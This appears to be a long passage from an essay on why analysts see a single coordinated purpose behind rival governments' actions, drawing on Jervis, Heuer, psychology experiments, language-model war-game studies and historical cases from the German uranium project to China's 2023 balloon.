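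Other writers treat firms as separate players. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. They argue that companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as access to government contracts and to markets that would otherwise exclude them. A model with one player per country could not represent this proposal, because it depends on companies and governments wanting different things and trading with each other.

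### Language models in the place of states

Some researchers now study crises by having language models play the countries. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested several models in a simulated world of eight nations. Each simulation used a single model, with a separate copy deciding for each nation. The models tended to escalate and build up arms, sometimes abruptly. In 2025 Alexander Duffy and colleagues published software that lets language models play *Diplomacy*, a board game about Europe before the First World War, with one model for each great power. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three models against one another as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all of his 21 games.

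Such experiments are useful for learning how a model would behave if officials asked it for advice. As forecasts of state behavior, they share the main weakness of the two-player games. One model makes every decision for its country, so nobody inside the government can obstruct a policy, as a finance minister might by refusing the money or a general by leaking the plan. If a country changes course between two runs, the cause is chance in the model's output rather than a change in who prevails at home.

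Giving each country several simulated officials may not solve this. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared how teams of national security experts and language models simulating such teams played a war game. The simulated team members agreed with one another much too readily. To study how a divided government behaves, a researcher would have to make the simulated officials disagree and then decide how much influence to give each one.

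## Why observers see one purpose behind a rival's actions

Researchers who simulate a government can choose how many decision-makers it has, but analysts of a real government have to infer this from what its people do. They can easily mistake the actions of many people for those of a single decision-maker.

### From scattered acts to a plan

American readers may notice this tendency most easily when the government being observed is their own. An analyst in Beijing who has followed American chip policy since December 2025 would first collect the actions she can see: the arrests for smuggling H200 chips, Trump's simultaneous decision to allow sales of the same chip in return for a share of the proceeds, and the later licence rule for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies.

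She then supposes that a single planner is behind all these acts. They make sense as one plan if somebody in Washington wants Chinese firms to depend on American chips and to buy them only through a channel that the American government controls and taxes. The arrests block one way to get chips outside that channel, and the data-centre rule blocks another.

Once an observer believes that a single planner is behind the events, she no longer needs accidents or rivalries to explain them. The prosecutors had already obtained two guilty pleas, so they had probably started work long before Trump made up his mind. Their warnings about national security also fit badly with a sales campaign. She dismisses these facts as minor details or treats them as cover for the plan.

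Once an analyst believes that a rival's actions share one purpose, that belief affects what she notices. If an export licence takes months, she sees pressure on Beijing where an American official might see an understaffed office. She then counts the delay as further evidence of the purpose, although she read it as pressure only because she already believed in that purpose.

An analyst who sees one purpose behind a rival's actions may be right, and detectives do catch gangs by asking who would benefit from several crimes at once. But the actions could also share a cause without anyone having planned them together. For example, Chinese demand for chips creates smugglers, customers for Nvidia and a rental market abroad, and different American officials deal with each. An analyst who leaves out the facts that don't fit a single purpose loses evidence that might have shown which explanation was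 correct.

### Jervis on seeing too much coordination

The American political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1968, and again in a chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), that decision-makers tend to see other governments' behaviour as more centralised, planned and coordinated than it is. One reason is that people like to fit complicated events into a pattern. Another is that officials see another government's finished policy but little of the bargaining, misunderstanding and disobedience that went into it, so they look for a goal that would make the policy sensible. Jervis observed that they do this even though they know they could not explain their own government's policies this way.

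He also suggested that governments learn about one another mostly through foreign ministries, and so mistake the ministry's position for the whole government's.

During the Vietnam War, the accidental timing of some American air raids looked deliberate. On 2 and 4 December 1966, American aircraft bombed targets near Hanoi while Polish diplomats were arranging talks in Warsaw between the United States and North Vietnam. President Johnson had approved the targets in November, but bad weather had delayed the raids. The Poles took the raids for deliberate pressure and protested. Johnson then let more raids go ahead on 13 and 14 December, against the advice of several senior officials, and the talks never took place. An observer in Hanoi who saw one policy behind all the raids would have been wrong about the timing of the first ones but closer to the truth about the later ones, because by then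 Johnson knew how they would look.

Observers do sometimes see factions in another government, especially when they want to keep a good opinion of its leader. In October 1943 Winston Churchill received a rude message from Stalin about the convoys that carried supplies to Russia. Churchill had met Stalin the year before and got on with him. He told Roosevelt he hoped the message came from "the machine" rather than from Stalin, because it had taken twelve days to prepare. Soviet archives have since given little support to the idea that colleagues were forcing Stalin to act as he did. Jervis's hypothesis describes a tendency, and a friendly observer can make the opposite mistake of seeing too much division.

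### Heuer's version for analysts

Richards Heuer, who spent much of his career at the CIA, adapted the idea for intelligence analysts in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles he wrote for the agency's internal use between 1978 and 1986. He described a bias in favour of perceiving centralised direction. He argued that analysts who think a foreign government is following a coherent plan will overestimate how well they can predict its actions. When those actions contradict one another, they will suspect cunning before they consider weak leadership or bargaining among officials. An analyst who reasons like this can keep believing in a plan whatever the government does, because they treat even inconsistent behaviour as evidence of it.

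Heuer connected this bias with a more general preference for causes over chance. One of his examples was wartime London, where people had theories about why German bombs fell on some districts and spared others, and chose where to live accordingly. In 1946 the actuary R. D. Clarke tested such theories by dividing part of south London into 576 equal squares, on which 537 flying bombs had fallen. If the bombs fell at random, with an average of λ = 537/576 per square, the number of squares with exactly *n* hits should be about

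576 × e^(−λ) × λⁿ / n!

| Hits in a square | Squares Clarke counted | Squares expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 229 | 227 |
| 1 | 211 | 211 |
| 2 | 93 | 99 |
| 3 | 35 | 31 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 or more | 1 | 2 |

The match is very close. Some squares took four hits while 229 took none, but the Germans had chosen London as the target, not the individual squares. A Londoner would have been right to infer from the craters that they were aiming at the city, but wrong to infer that they were aiming at his street. Similarly, a government may have a general aim in technology without having chosen most of the particular purchases and deals that an analyst sees.

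### When it is reasonable to suppose a plan

Analysts can fairly reply to Jervis and Heuer that analysis is limited to the available evidence. Many governments hide their internal disputes, so a report that describes one policy and no disagreement over it may include everything its writer could find out.

The absence of public dispute is weaker evidence of unity in a secretive country than in an open one. Suppose that half of all governments are divided over some policy, and that united governments never quarrel in public. In an open country, a divided government quarrels in public eight times out of ten. If an observer there sees no quarrel, the chance that the government is divided falls from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent. In a secretive country, a divided government quarrels in public only one time in ten, so seeing no quarrel lowers the chance only to about 47 per cent. An analyst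 who concludes from silence in a secretive country that the government is united, or that it is hiding a power struggle, is therefore making a mistake.

A second answer is that wrongly assuming a rival has a plan may be safer than missing a real one. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph, Abbe (2026) points out that mistaking a hostile group for a friendly one can do far more harm than the reverse. She offers this as a reason biases against outsiders are common across cultures. It could also give a defence ministry reason to assume the worst.

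The argument can be put as a sum. Let q be the chance that the rival has a hostile plan, M the loss from being caught unprepared, and F the cost of preparing for a plan that doesn't exist. Preparing is better if

q > F / (F + M).

If M is 90 and F is 10, a government should prepare as soon as q exceeds 10 per cent, which justifies a good deal of caution. But a false alarm does more harm if the preparations frighten a harmless rival into arming, as in a security dilemma. If F is 60 and M is still 90, the threshold rises to 40 per cent.

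The calculation also concerns what a government should do, which is different from what its analysts should believe. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that a rival plans to attack, but writes "the rival plans to attack" because a surprise attack would do so much harm. The minister who reads this will properly add his own safety margin, not knowing that the analyst has already added one.

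### Experiments on group minds

In 2012 the psychologists Adam Waytz and Liane Young published four small experiments on when people treat a group as if it had a mind. Online volunteers gave ratings from 1 to 7. In one experiment, 24 people rated how much each of 20 groups, including the New York Yankees, the US Marine Corps and all Facebook users, had a mind of its own, meaning that it could plan, intend and think for itself. They then rated the average member of each group in the same way. The more mind people ascribed to a group, the less they ascribed to its members, with a correlation of −0.60 across the 20 groups. When 18 other people rated 20 different groups, the correlation was −0.71.

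Those groups differed in many ways, so Waytz and Young then told 62 people about student clubs and varied how they described the same club. In one version, the members of the drama club all came from Ypsilanti, Michigan, lived in the same house and had just performed together. In the other, they came from all over the world, lived all over the city and had performed separately. In a final experiment, 25 people watched two animated films of fish, one of a shoal that swam together and one of fish of different sizes that didn't.

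| Average rating | Close-knit clubs | Loose clubs | Coordinated fish | Uncoordinated fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group has a mind | 4.48 | 3.15 | 4.72 | 3.36 |
| Its average member has a mind | 5.43 | 6.05 | 2.52 | 5.16 |
| The group is responsible for its actions | 5.16 | 3.89 | 5.28 | 3.36 |
| Its average member is responsible for the group's actions | 4.49 | 3.38 | 4.16 | 2.68 |

The people who read about the clubs learned nothing about how a club made decisions. They inferred a common mind from shared origins, shared housing and a shared performance. Foreign observers get similar cues from a military parade or a unanimous vote at a party congress, neither of which shows how the generals or the delegates settle a disagreement.

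The experiments are limited by their small samples, and none of the groups was a foreign government, although they included the US Navy and Congress. People thought that even the close-knit clubs had less of a mind than their members did. Waytz and Young left open whether the trade-off is a mistake. It may be, because earlier research on the actual mental capacities of groups and their members had found either no relation between the two or a positive one.

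When people rated responsibility, they blamed members more for what their group did if they thought the group had a mind, even though they thought these members had less of a mind of their own. Abbe describes a related error in foreign policy, the single-motive fallacy, in which observers assume that everyone who serves a regime believes in it. She gives it as one reason the American occupation authorities purged senior members of the Baath Party in Iraq in 2003, which made a stable transition much harder. She warns that Americans could make the same mistake about Chinese soldiers, some of whom may join the Communist Party mainly to get promoted.

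Wording may affect such judgements too. *The Paradox of Group Mind* suggests that people see less mind in "a group of people" than in "people in a group", because the second phrase draws attention to individuals. It also cites earlier research in which people readily accepted that a company intends to release a product but found it strange to say that it feels joy. If this holds for countries, most readers will accept "China wants" as ordinary English without asking who in China is meant.

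States are abstract, so people usually need something concrete to represent them. *Personifying the State* (Dolan and McGraw, 2007) compared the effects of representing a state by its leader and by an institution such as a parliament. When a leader represented the state, people tended to form an opinion of it as they received information, rather than later from memory, and they held that opinion more strongly. An editor who illustrates every article about Chinese chips with a photograph of Xi Jinping may therefore be making readers surer of their views about China. Whether the photograph misleads them depends on whether Xi made the decision that the article describes.

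### Surveys of Americans and Chinese

Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, and his co-authors Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek looked for the reasoning behind the security dilemma among ordinary people in China and the United States, using parallel survey experiments published in 2024. In both countries they found the pattern the theory predicts, in which people fail to realise how threatening their own side's defensive acts look to the other. It was especially marked among the Chinese respondents. They also tested a popular remedy, imagining the situation from the other side's point of view. This changed which policies people supported, but it often made them favour escalation.

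Abbe, who reviews this research, concludes that imagining oneself in a rival's place can backfire when people already feel threatened. They may find good reasons for the rival to be hostile. When the rival is a country, the exercise may also strengthen an assumption that an analyst ought to be checking, because taking "China's perspective" requires supposing that China has one.

Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel surveys in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They tried four reminders that theorists expect to calm people down:

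- that weapons for defence can be distinguished from weapons for attack
- that the two economies depend on each other
- that both countries have nuclear weapons
- that each side's fears feed the other's

None of them easily reduced the sense of threat.

An opponent's nationality can affect how people behave even when the opponent is a single student. Gries's *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict* describes a two-player game, played for real rewards by 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese college students, in which each player could strike first to avoid being struck. Chinese and Japanese players struck first more often against each other and against Americans than against their compatriots. The opponents had no government or army behind them, so these players were apparently judging a person by what they thought of that person's country.

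These studies measure how people judge the motives of another country or its citizens. They don't establish whether people imagine a single decision-maker or a divided government, and a person could fear a divided rival as much as a united one. The studies are therefore better evidence that suspicion is hard to change than that it comes from attributing unified goals.

Chinese and American observers may also look for motives in different places. Abbe cites experiments by Chi-yue Chiu and colleagues on people who want a quick, definite answer, as people often do when tired or short of time. In this state, Americans explained behaviour more by the character of individuals, and Chinese participants more by the character of groups. Hurried officials in Beijing might therefore be more inclined to attribute an event to "America", and hurried officials in Washington to attribute it to Xi. But these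 results are averages over volunteers, and Abbe also reports a comparison of Americans and Chinese on twelve mental tasks that found very few differences.

### How far this applies to professionals

Most of these volunteers had no training, access to secret reports or reason to care whether they were right. An intelligence analyst, by contrast, may spend years studying one country and has colleagues who check her drafts.

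Some evidence suggests that political elites and groups make decisions more like ordinary individuals than one might hope. In 2022 Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from giving the same treatment to political elites and to the general public. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two make decisions. The same year, he and three colleagues published three large experiments on whether groups correct individuals' biases. One such bias was the tendency to see other people's acts as intentional. Groups were as prone to it as individuals, whether they had a leader or decided as equals, and diverse groups did about as well as groups of similar people. In a 2025 experiment by Carly Wayne, Kertzer and others, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, then revised it less when new information arrived.

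*The Damocles Delusion* combines experiments in the United States and China with a survey of Russian elites and a large collection of Cold War texts by American foreign policy officials. It concludes that people who feel that their state is powerful rely more on intuition and prior beliefs, and so perceive larger threats. Knowing about a bias may not do much to correct it. In a book published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Heuer compared such biases to optical illusions, which still deceive people who fully understand them.

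Still, none of these elite samples consisted of analysts doing their ordinary job, with weeks to spend and a reviewer to satisfy. The experiments make it likely that professionals share the tendency, but they can't show how often it has distorted an actual assessment. Finding that out requires comparing assessments with what the rival was really doing, or at least with what the evidence supported at the time. Jervis later pointed out that these are different tests, since the quality of an analyst's reasoning doesn't determine whether the conclusion is correct.

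### Leaders and agencies read different signs

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) draws on about 30,000 archival documents to examine which signs governments used to judge an adversary's intentions. It covers three cases: Britain and Nazi Germany before the Second World War; the Carter administration and the Soviet Union as détente collapsed; and the Reagan administration and the Soviet Union at the end of the Cold War. Under one theory, observers would watch for sacrifices, such as troop withdrawals, that a government with bad intentions would be unlikely to make. Under another, they would watch the adversary's military capability. Neither theory fitted all observers. Leaders relied on their own expectations and on vivid information, above all personal impressions. Intelligence agencies relied mainly on the adversary's weapons and forces, which they had the staff and equipment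 to count.

After his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he thought Hitler would keep his word. Vansittart, who had warned about Germany for years, was unimpressed. Meanwhile, British intelligence officers were estimating the size of the German air force and army.

Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw the Soviet intervention in the Horn of Africa as a sign of expansionist aims. The secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought Soviet leaders were taking opportunities as they came. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter said on television that the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else in his time in office.

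Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev over four summit meetings between 1985 and 1988. American intelligence agencies were slower to revise their view, because the Soviet Union still had most of its weapons.

Yarhi-Milo studied how observers judge a state's intentions. She did not ask whether they exaggerate its unity, but the signs she found them using make that easy to do. A president who judges a state by talking to its leader sees one mind behind its actions because he has met only one person. An agency that counts missiles combines the results of many people's decisions into one total, which doesn't show who wanted the missiles or why.

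Reagan's trust in Gorbachev turned out to be largely justified. But in August 1991 the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, joined an attempt to overthrow Gorbachev. His apparent sincerity could not have ruled this out, so the agencies' caution made some sense, although they had based it mostly on weapons counts.

Her cases also show that the observing government is no more unified than the one it observes. A Soviet analyst asking in 1978 what "Washington" believed about Soviet intentions would have got one answer from Vance and another from Brzezinski.

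## Past threat assessments compared with the archives

Historians need a rival's own records to find out whether an analyst was right about its purposes. Governments rarely open those records while the people who made the decisions still hold power. Allied troops captured German records in 1945, and many Soviet records became available after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Chinese army's archives remain closed, so what outsiders know about its 2007 missile test and 2023 balloon comes largely from American officials with their own aims.

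### The German uranium project

In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. He wrote that "Germany has actually stopped the sale of uranium" from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. He suggested this might be because the son of a senior German diplomat worked at the Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American experiments. Einstein thus hinted at one purpose behind a trade ban, a family tie and some laboratory work. His evidence was thin, but the German army did start a uranium project the next month.

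According to *The Race for the Bomb*, by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never built an industrial programme. The Americans who built the atomic bomb continued to fear a German project as determined as their own, partly because Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel Prize winner, was working for Germany. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, sent a mission called Alsos to Europe to find out how far the Germans had got. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read captured papers that convinced him there was no German bomb.

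Several German groups worked on nuclear research during the war. Army Ordnance had physicists under Kurt Diebner, the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics had another group, and the postal ministry had a third. *German nuclear program during World War II*, an encyclopedia article, quotes an assessment that found the "enemy effort" lacking in "unity of purpose" and described bickering over materials and a reluctance to share information. Early in 1942 the army handed the work to the Reich Research Council, but the directors of nine institutes kept setting their own objectives.

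Mark Walker's history of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics, *Eine Waffenschmiede* (2005), has a chapter titled "Heisenberg contra Diebner". Diebner's team got better results by arranging uranium in cubes, while Heisenberg's team used plates for much of the war. In early 1945 Heisenberg's team finally hung 664 cubes in heavy water at Haigerloch, but the reactor did not sustain a chain reaction. Several hundred more cubes were elsewhere in Germany. Timothy Koeth and Miriam Hiebert, who traced some of the surviving cubes, argued in 2019 that pooling the uranium would have brought the Germans much closer to a working reactor, though they would also have needed more heavy water.

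After the war, people also attributed a single purpose to the German scientists. Heisenberg's account encouraged the belief that they had not really been working on a weapon, and Goudsmit argued that they had not understood how to make one. In *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, Walker rejected both versions, arguing that the project was a weapons programme and that its scientists knew what they were doing. He later argued that when Heisenberg visited Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in 1941, he hoped to learn how far the Americans had got, because he feared American atomic bombs falling on Germany.

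The Allies overestimated the unity of the German nuclear project, but disunity was probably not the main reason it failed. The army had concluded that fission would not contribute significantly to the war, so it never asked for factories like the ones the Americans were building. A perfectly united project of the same size would not have produced a bomb either. The Allies' larger mistake was therefore to overestimate the project's scale, which was reasonable given the danger of a German bomb.

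### The missile gap

In August 1957 Soviet engineers successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the SS-6, before the United States had one. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that Soviet factories were mass-producing ICBMs. Many American politicians and officers concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States.

American intelligence agencies made their forecasts jointly, and an agency that disagreed could add a footnote. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published their February 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, along with later ones. The actual numbers come from a secret history by two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The August 1960 forecasts for mid-1961 are from the CIA's *Briefing Notes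 re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint estimate, February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| Air Force, February 1960 | 185 | 640 |
| CIA, August 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, August 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
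| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Launchers that existed | 4 | 91 |

Every forecast from 1960 was far too high. Even the Army and Navy, which came closest, expected more than ten times as many launchers in mid-1961 as there were.

American intelligence agencies had found no Soviet missile launchers outside the test ranges, so they reasoned partly from what Soviet leaders would want. In February 1960 they calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 would let the Soviet Union severely damage American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. They doubted that "Soviet planners" would think this worth a crash programme, and expected a smaller force for deterrence and pre-emptive attack. Major General James Walsh, the head of Air Force intelligence, thought the Soviet goal was "decisive military superiority", so he forecast many more missiles for later years.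 Both sides treated the Soviet Union as a single planner with one goal, and disagreed about how ambitious that goal was.

In their August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the agencies admitted that they had too little direct evidence to establish the scale of the programme and relied in part on arguments from Soviet strategic ideas. The head of Army intelligence objected in a footnote that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that setting it aside as insufficient led to overestimates. His objection was reasonable, since a working group had evaluated about 95 suspected launch locations earlier that year and confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam.

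In 1961, satellite photographs and reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, largely settled how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union had. The US agencies cut their estimate in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Air Force intelligence still estimated about 50 launchers, partly because "the USSR's current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". This reasoning treated Soviet intentions as evidence of Soviet weapons, although analysts usually use a rival's weapons as part of the evidence for its intentions.

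The agencies mainly misjudged Soviet capability rather than Soviet unity. According to Parkinson and Potter, their major mistake was not knowing that the Soviet side had decided to deploy very few SS-6 missiles, which were too cumbersome to use in large numbers. Soviet missile designers did compete with one another, and a rival bureau built the missile that followed the SS-6. But a unified state waiting for a better missile would also have deployed few SS-6s, and Khrushchev's false boasts could have come from a leader in full control.

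The American government was more visibly divided. Bird and Bird point out that the worst exaggerations came from the Air Force, the service most likely to gain money from a large Soviet threat. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave much lower figures. This does not prove bad faith, since officers may sincerely believe what suits their service. In its 1968 paper *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, the CIA said that the estimates had contributed to the crisis but had not caused it, because the Soviet surge in missiles and space flight had also influenced policymakers and the public.

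The September 1961 joint forecast for mid-1963 was right. The analysts still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. But they based their number largely on what they could learn about construction sites, so they could predict the force two years ahead without settling the argument about Soviet aims.

### Team B

By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States, and American agencies' forecasts had been too low for several years. Critics blamed the analysts for assuming that Soviet leaders thought like them. In 1976 the CIA director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts assess the same evidence separately. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the panel on Soviet objectives, which became known as Team B.

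Team B complained that official analysts looked at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the report with a sympathetic introduction, counts this habit among the faults that still affect American assessments. Team B read the programmes together and concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking military superiority as part of a drive for global dominance.

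Reading the programmes together is reasonable if one authority directs them all, but it can lead analysts to treat missing evidence as suspicious. Team B found no sign that the Soviet navy had deployed a system for detecting submarines by means other than sound. It wrote that this absence was difficult to understand and that the navy might already have deployed one.

The Soviet build-up was smaller than Team B expected. The political scientist Anne Hessing Cahn found that Team B had predicted about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the Soviet Union had 235. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and Cold War historian quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*, later judged that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. In 1989 the CIA found that nearly every official estimate from 1974 to 1986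 had also overstated how fast Soviet strategic forces would modernise.

The best evidence on whether the Soviet state pursued a unified goal comes from interviews with former Soviet officers, officials and weapons designers, which John Hines and colleagues published in 1995. Interviewees said that the industrial ministries had enough influence to deliver more weapons than the armed forces had requested, including some types that the officers did not want. American analysts had taken the resulting arsenal for a sign of Soviet strategy. The testimony is biased, because retired generals have an obvious reason to blame the factories, but it suggests that Team B mistook pressure from industry for a plan. The official analysts often made a milder form of the same mistake.

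Team B was also right about some things. Soviet officers did plan seriously for fighting a nuclear war, and the Senate Intelligence Committee, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, found some of the team's criticisms valid, especially on technical intelligence. But the committee objected that the team on Soviet objectives reflected "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion". A panel whose members already agree can easily see a single purpose in the government it studies.

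### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In at least one field, American suspicions in the 1970s were too mild. The Soviet Union signed the convention banning biological weapons in 1972. According to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it was then starting a massive expansion of its own programme. The convention did not provide for inspections. Britain had proposed on-site verification, but the final American-Soviet text left it out, according to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland.

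Western agencies became suspicious of a Soviet biological weapons programme after anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The agencies learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain.

In *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation at the centre of the Soviet biological weapons programme, writes that nearly every important government institution took part. He includes the defence, health and agriculture ministries, the Academy of Sciences, the KGB and the party's Central Committee. If he is right, the programme was state policy rather than something scientists and generals hid from their leaders, and the West misjudged the Soviet Union's intention to comply with the Biological Weapons Convention and the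 size of its programme.

It is harder to establish how much Mikhail Gorbachev knew. The American and British ambassadors protested in Moscow on 14 May 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, wrote to Gorbachev and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, about the matter. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that has published documents from the episode, says Gorbachev's role up to then is unclear. Zaikov may have been telling Gorbachev something new or recording what Gorbachev already knew. Alibek claimed that Gorbachev had approved a five-year plan for the programme in the 1980s. Many Soviet diplomats probably knew little about the programme, so a sincere denial from one would have been weak evidence that it did not exist.

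In his testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the historian Milton Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that American deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention. American agencies had fed Soviet intelligence false reports of a continuing American programme, which could have led Soviet officials to believe that the Americans were violating the convention too. Leitenberg noted that the Central Committee documents he had seen, which date from 1986 to 1992, never mention the deception. Soviet intelligence had also never found where such a programme might be.

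Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, ordered an end to offensive biological weapons work in 1992, but according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the programme continued at least into the 1990s. The army may have disobeyed him, or he may have tolerated the work. Foreign inspectors never got into the main military laboratories, so they could not find out which.

### China's anti-satellite test and balloon

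On 11 January 2007, China's military destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite with a missile. China had given no warning, and its foreign ministry made no public statement about the test until 23 January, according to the Congressional Research Service report *China's Anti-Satellite Weapon Test*.

Some American observers saw China's 2007 anti-satellite (ASAT) test as a deliberate message, either a warning to the United States or an attempt to force it into talks on space weapons. Gregory Kulacki and Jeffrey Lewis disputed both readings in *A Different View of China's ASAT Test* (2007), a presentation at the Carnegie Endowment. Others wondered whether the military had acted on its own. President George W. Bush's national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, suggested that China's top leaders might not have known in advance. Time reported that many China specialists doubted this, though the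 magazine thought the foreign ministry might well not have known.

An analysis that the Carnegie Endowment (2007) published soon after the test similarly argued that the foreign ministry had known nothing about it and that, outside the military units concerned, perhaps only President Hu Jintao knew. *Motives and Implications Behind China's ASAT Test*, from the Jamestown Foundation, another Washington research group, cites interviews suggesting an earlier case, in 2004, in which the navy did not tell the foreign ministry that one of its submarines would pass through Japanese waters. But it also raises the possibility that Chinese officials were unwilling to acknowledge the satellite test, which would also explain their silence.

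American intelligence had detected two earlier tests of the system, in July 2005 and February 2006, and the American government had not protested. The Space Review quoted a suggestion that China's leaders therefore saw the third test as a minor item, "somewhere on page 47 of the agenda". On this view, the leaders approved the test without anyone thinking hard about how foreigners would react. That would be a failure of coordination between people who may have agreed that China should have such a weapon.

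A similar question arose in early February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Chinese officials called it a stray weather craft, according to The Vibes in *US says China gave up intel secrets with balloon shoot-down* (2023). An American official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that the balloon's manufacturer was an approved supplier of the Chinese army. Within days, American officials told members of Congress that Xi Jinping might not have known about the mission, according to CNN (2023).

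President Biden went further at a fundraising event that June. He said that Xi had been upset because he didn't know the balloon was there, and that this was a great embarrassment for dictators. A person briefed on the intelligence said this matched the government's private assessment, according to The Irish Times in *Biden says dictator Xi not informed about spy balloon by officials* (2023). Biden spoke the day after his secretary of state finished a visit to Beijing that the balloon had delayed. The claim that Xi hadn't known may have been true, but it was also convenient because it made it easier to resume talks with him.

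Even if Xi did not know about this flight, he may have approved the programme that sent it. The US Institute of Peace's *Beijing and the Balloon* describes a large military programme that has flown balloons around the world, and calls it plausible that the route over American missile sites was intentional. But the Pentagon said later in 2023 that it did not think the balloon had collected intelligence over the United States, and General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, suggested that winds had blown it off course. An army and its leader can want the same things even when the leader does not know about an operation or the operators lose control of it. There is no public evidence in either Chinese case that the army and the leader wanted different things.

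### Moderates who needed help

At the Potsdam Conference in July 1945, Harry Truman thought Stalin resembled Tom Pendergast, the Kansas City political boss who had helped Truman's career. Time reported that Truman recalled thinking Stalin would keep his agreements but "had a Politburo on his hands like the 80th Congress". The Republican 80th Congress obstructed Truman from 1947, so he had understood Stalin's position by analogy with his own. In June 1948, two weeks before the Soviet blockade of Berlin began, he told a crowd in Oregon that he liked "old Joe" but that Stalin was a prisoner of the Politburo.

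Others shared Truman's view. After the Yalta Conference in February 1945, Soviet conduct in Poland and Romania disappointed the Americans. Secretary of State Edward Stettinius thought Stalin might have run into trouble with the Politburo for having been too friendly at Yalta. This explanation let him, like Churchill in 1943, keep a good opinion of Stalin by blaming the people around him.

Soviet records, however, show Stalin taking a harder line than his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Vladimir Pechatnov published Stalin's correspondence with the Politburo from late 1945 and 1946 as *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will*. In it Stalin, writing while on holiday, rebukes Molotov for making procedural concessions to the Western powers and relaxing censorship of foreign reporters. He tells the other Politburo members that he can no longer regard Molotov as his first deputy.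 They pass this on, and Molotov promises to earn back Stalin's trust. Stalin's colleagues did differ from him at times, but in this case he overruled a more accommodating one. Western concessions meant to help Stalin against his hard-liners would therefore have helped the man who set the hard line.

In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly supplied arms to Iran, at first through Israel. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, and William Casey, the CIA director, argued that the sales could strengthen moderates in Tehran and free Americans held hostage in Lebanon. The secretaries of state and defense, George Shultz and Caspar Weinberger, opposed the sales and doubted that there were any moderates to strengthen. Much of the case that moderates existed came from Manuchehr Ghorbanifar, an arms dealer acting as the go-between.

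In May 1986 McFarlane flew to Tehran, expecting to meet the president, the prime minister and the speaker of parliament, Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani. The congressional report *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987) calls them the three most powerful leaders under Ayatollah Khomeini. If those three were the moderates, they were already running the government and had little need for American missiles to gain influence. McFarlane met less senior officials instead and left without an agreement.

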